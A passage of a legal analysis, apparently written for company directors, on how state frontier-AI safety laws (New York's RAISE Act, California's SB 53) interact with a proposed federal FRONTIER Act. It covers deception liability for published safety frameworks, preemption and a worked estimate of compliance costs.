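A developer that publishes a safety framework tells the public how it will behave. If Congress removed the state duty to follow the framework, general laws against deception would still apply to those statements. The FTC has brought deception cases since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and its authority comes from federal law.

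California's version covers more than advertisements. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, and let a suit over them proceed. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question. A developer that publishes a framework partly to reassure customers would struggle to distinguish its position from Nike's.

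The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt a claim of this kind, because requiring a company to tell the truth in a voluntary statement does not impose a new duty to disclose. But the developer could argue that the state was using a general law to supervise a framework that Congress had placed under federal control. That argument would be stronger if the state claimed that the framework was inadequate than if it claimed that the company had ignored it.

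A promise must be specific to support an oversight claim. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to apply. Directors can check whether the company is keeping a promise that a person will monitor every agent test, and if they know it is breaking that promise, they also know it may be deceiving the public. But the company can withdraw a voluntary promise for the future, unlike a statutory duty. A board could therefore end much of this legal risk by truthfully announcing that the company no longer follows its framework, though customers and regulators would notice.

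### How much of the work carries over

Directors who hesitate to spend money on complying with the RAISE Act often hear that they lose little by doing so, because most of the work will be useful whatever Congress does. This is plainly true if Congress sets only a minimum standard, since stronger state rules would still apply.

If a federal ceiling displaced the state laws, the testing, the incident team and the reports to the board would stay much the same. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as making leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers national standards. The FRONTIER Act's nine framework topics largely match the states' ten, and its incident deadline and registration form closely match New York's. A developer would still have to adapt its framework to minimum requirements that Commerce would write.

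The argument is weakest under a bare moratorium, which would make the New York registration and the state filings useless. But incident records and test results would still help a company defend itself against fraud or nuisance claims.

Suppose compliance with the RAISE Act costs a developer $5 million in the first year. Its board sees a 30% chance of a ceiling that would waste $1 million of the work and a 10% chance of a moratorium that would waste all of it. The expected waste is:

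0.3 × $1 million + 0.1 × $5 million = $0.8 million

The developer could owe up to $13 million in New York penalties for ignoring the act for six months. These odds are invented, and directors may not use such a calculation to decide whether to obey the law. But the example shows that complying can be cheaper even for a company that expects Congress to act.

The calculation leaves out one real burden, duplicate reporting. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a federal statute that preempts state law. His criticism is fair for incident reporting. Under a federal floor, a developer might have to report one event to three states and a federal office while its engineers were still trying to contain it. The definitions might also differ. Future of Privacy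 Forum notes that the June draft covered incidents that caused no harm but left out deceptive models, which the state laws include. If a hurried company gave two governments inconsistent accounts, a plaintiff could later use the discrepancy against it. Still, California requires only four basic pieces of information, so the main burden is deciding which events qualify.

A company also cannot take back what it has published. If Congress preempted the publication requirement in July, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers would already have copies of the risk summaries published in March. However, California has required large developers to publish these summaries since January 2026. New York adds some detail to the framework, but this gives the public relatively little new information. A company with a serious objection to a particular disclosure can ask a court to block the requirement before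 it publishes.

The third cost could be larger. To satisfy New York's demand for detail, a developer might promise safeguards that a later federal rule would not require. The FRONTIER Act would still require the developer to follow its published framework, and would count each day of a breach as a separate violation. If the developer promised that a person would monitor every agent test and then failed to do this for ten days, the maximum federal penalty could be $10 million. Under SB 53, the same lapse might count as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

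The company could avoid this by revising its framework during the year before the federal duty began. But it would have to publish a reason for any material change while a state duty still applied, and weakening a safeguard just after Congress preempted the state laws would look bad. The company therefore has reason to describe in detail the safeguards it uses when writing the New York framework, and to promise only what it intends to keep doing.
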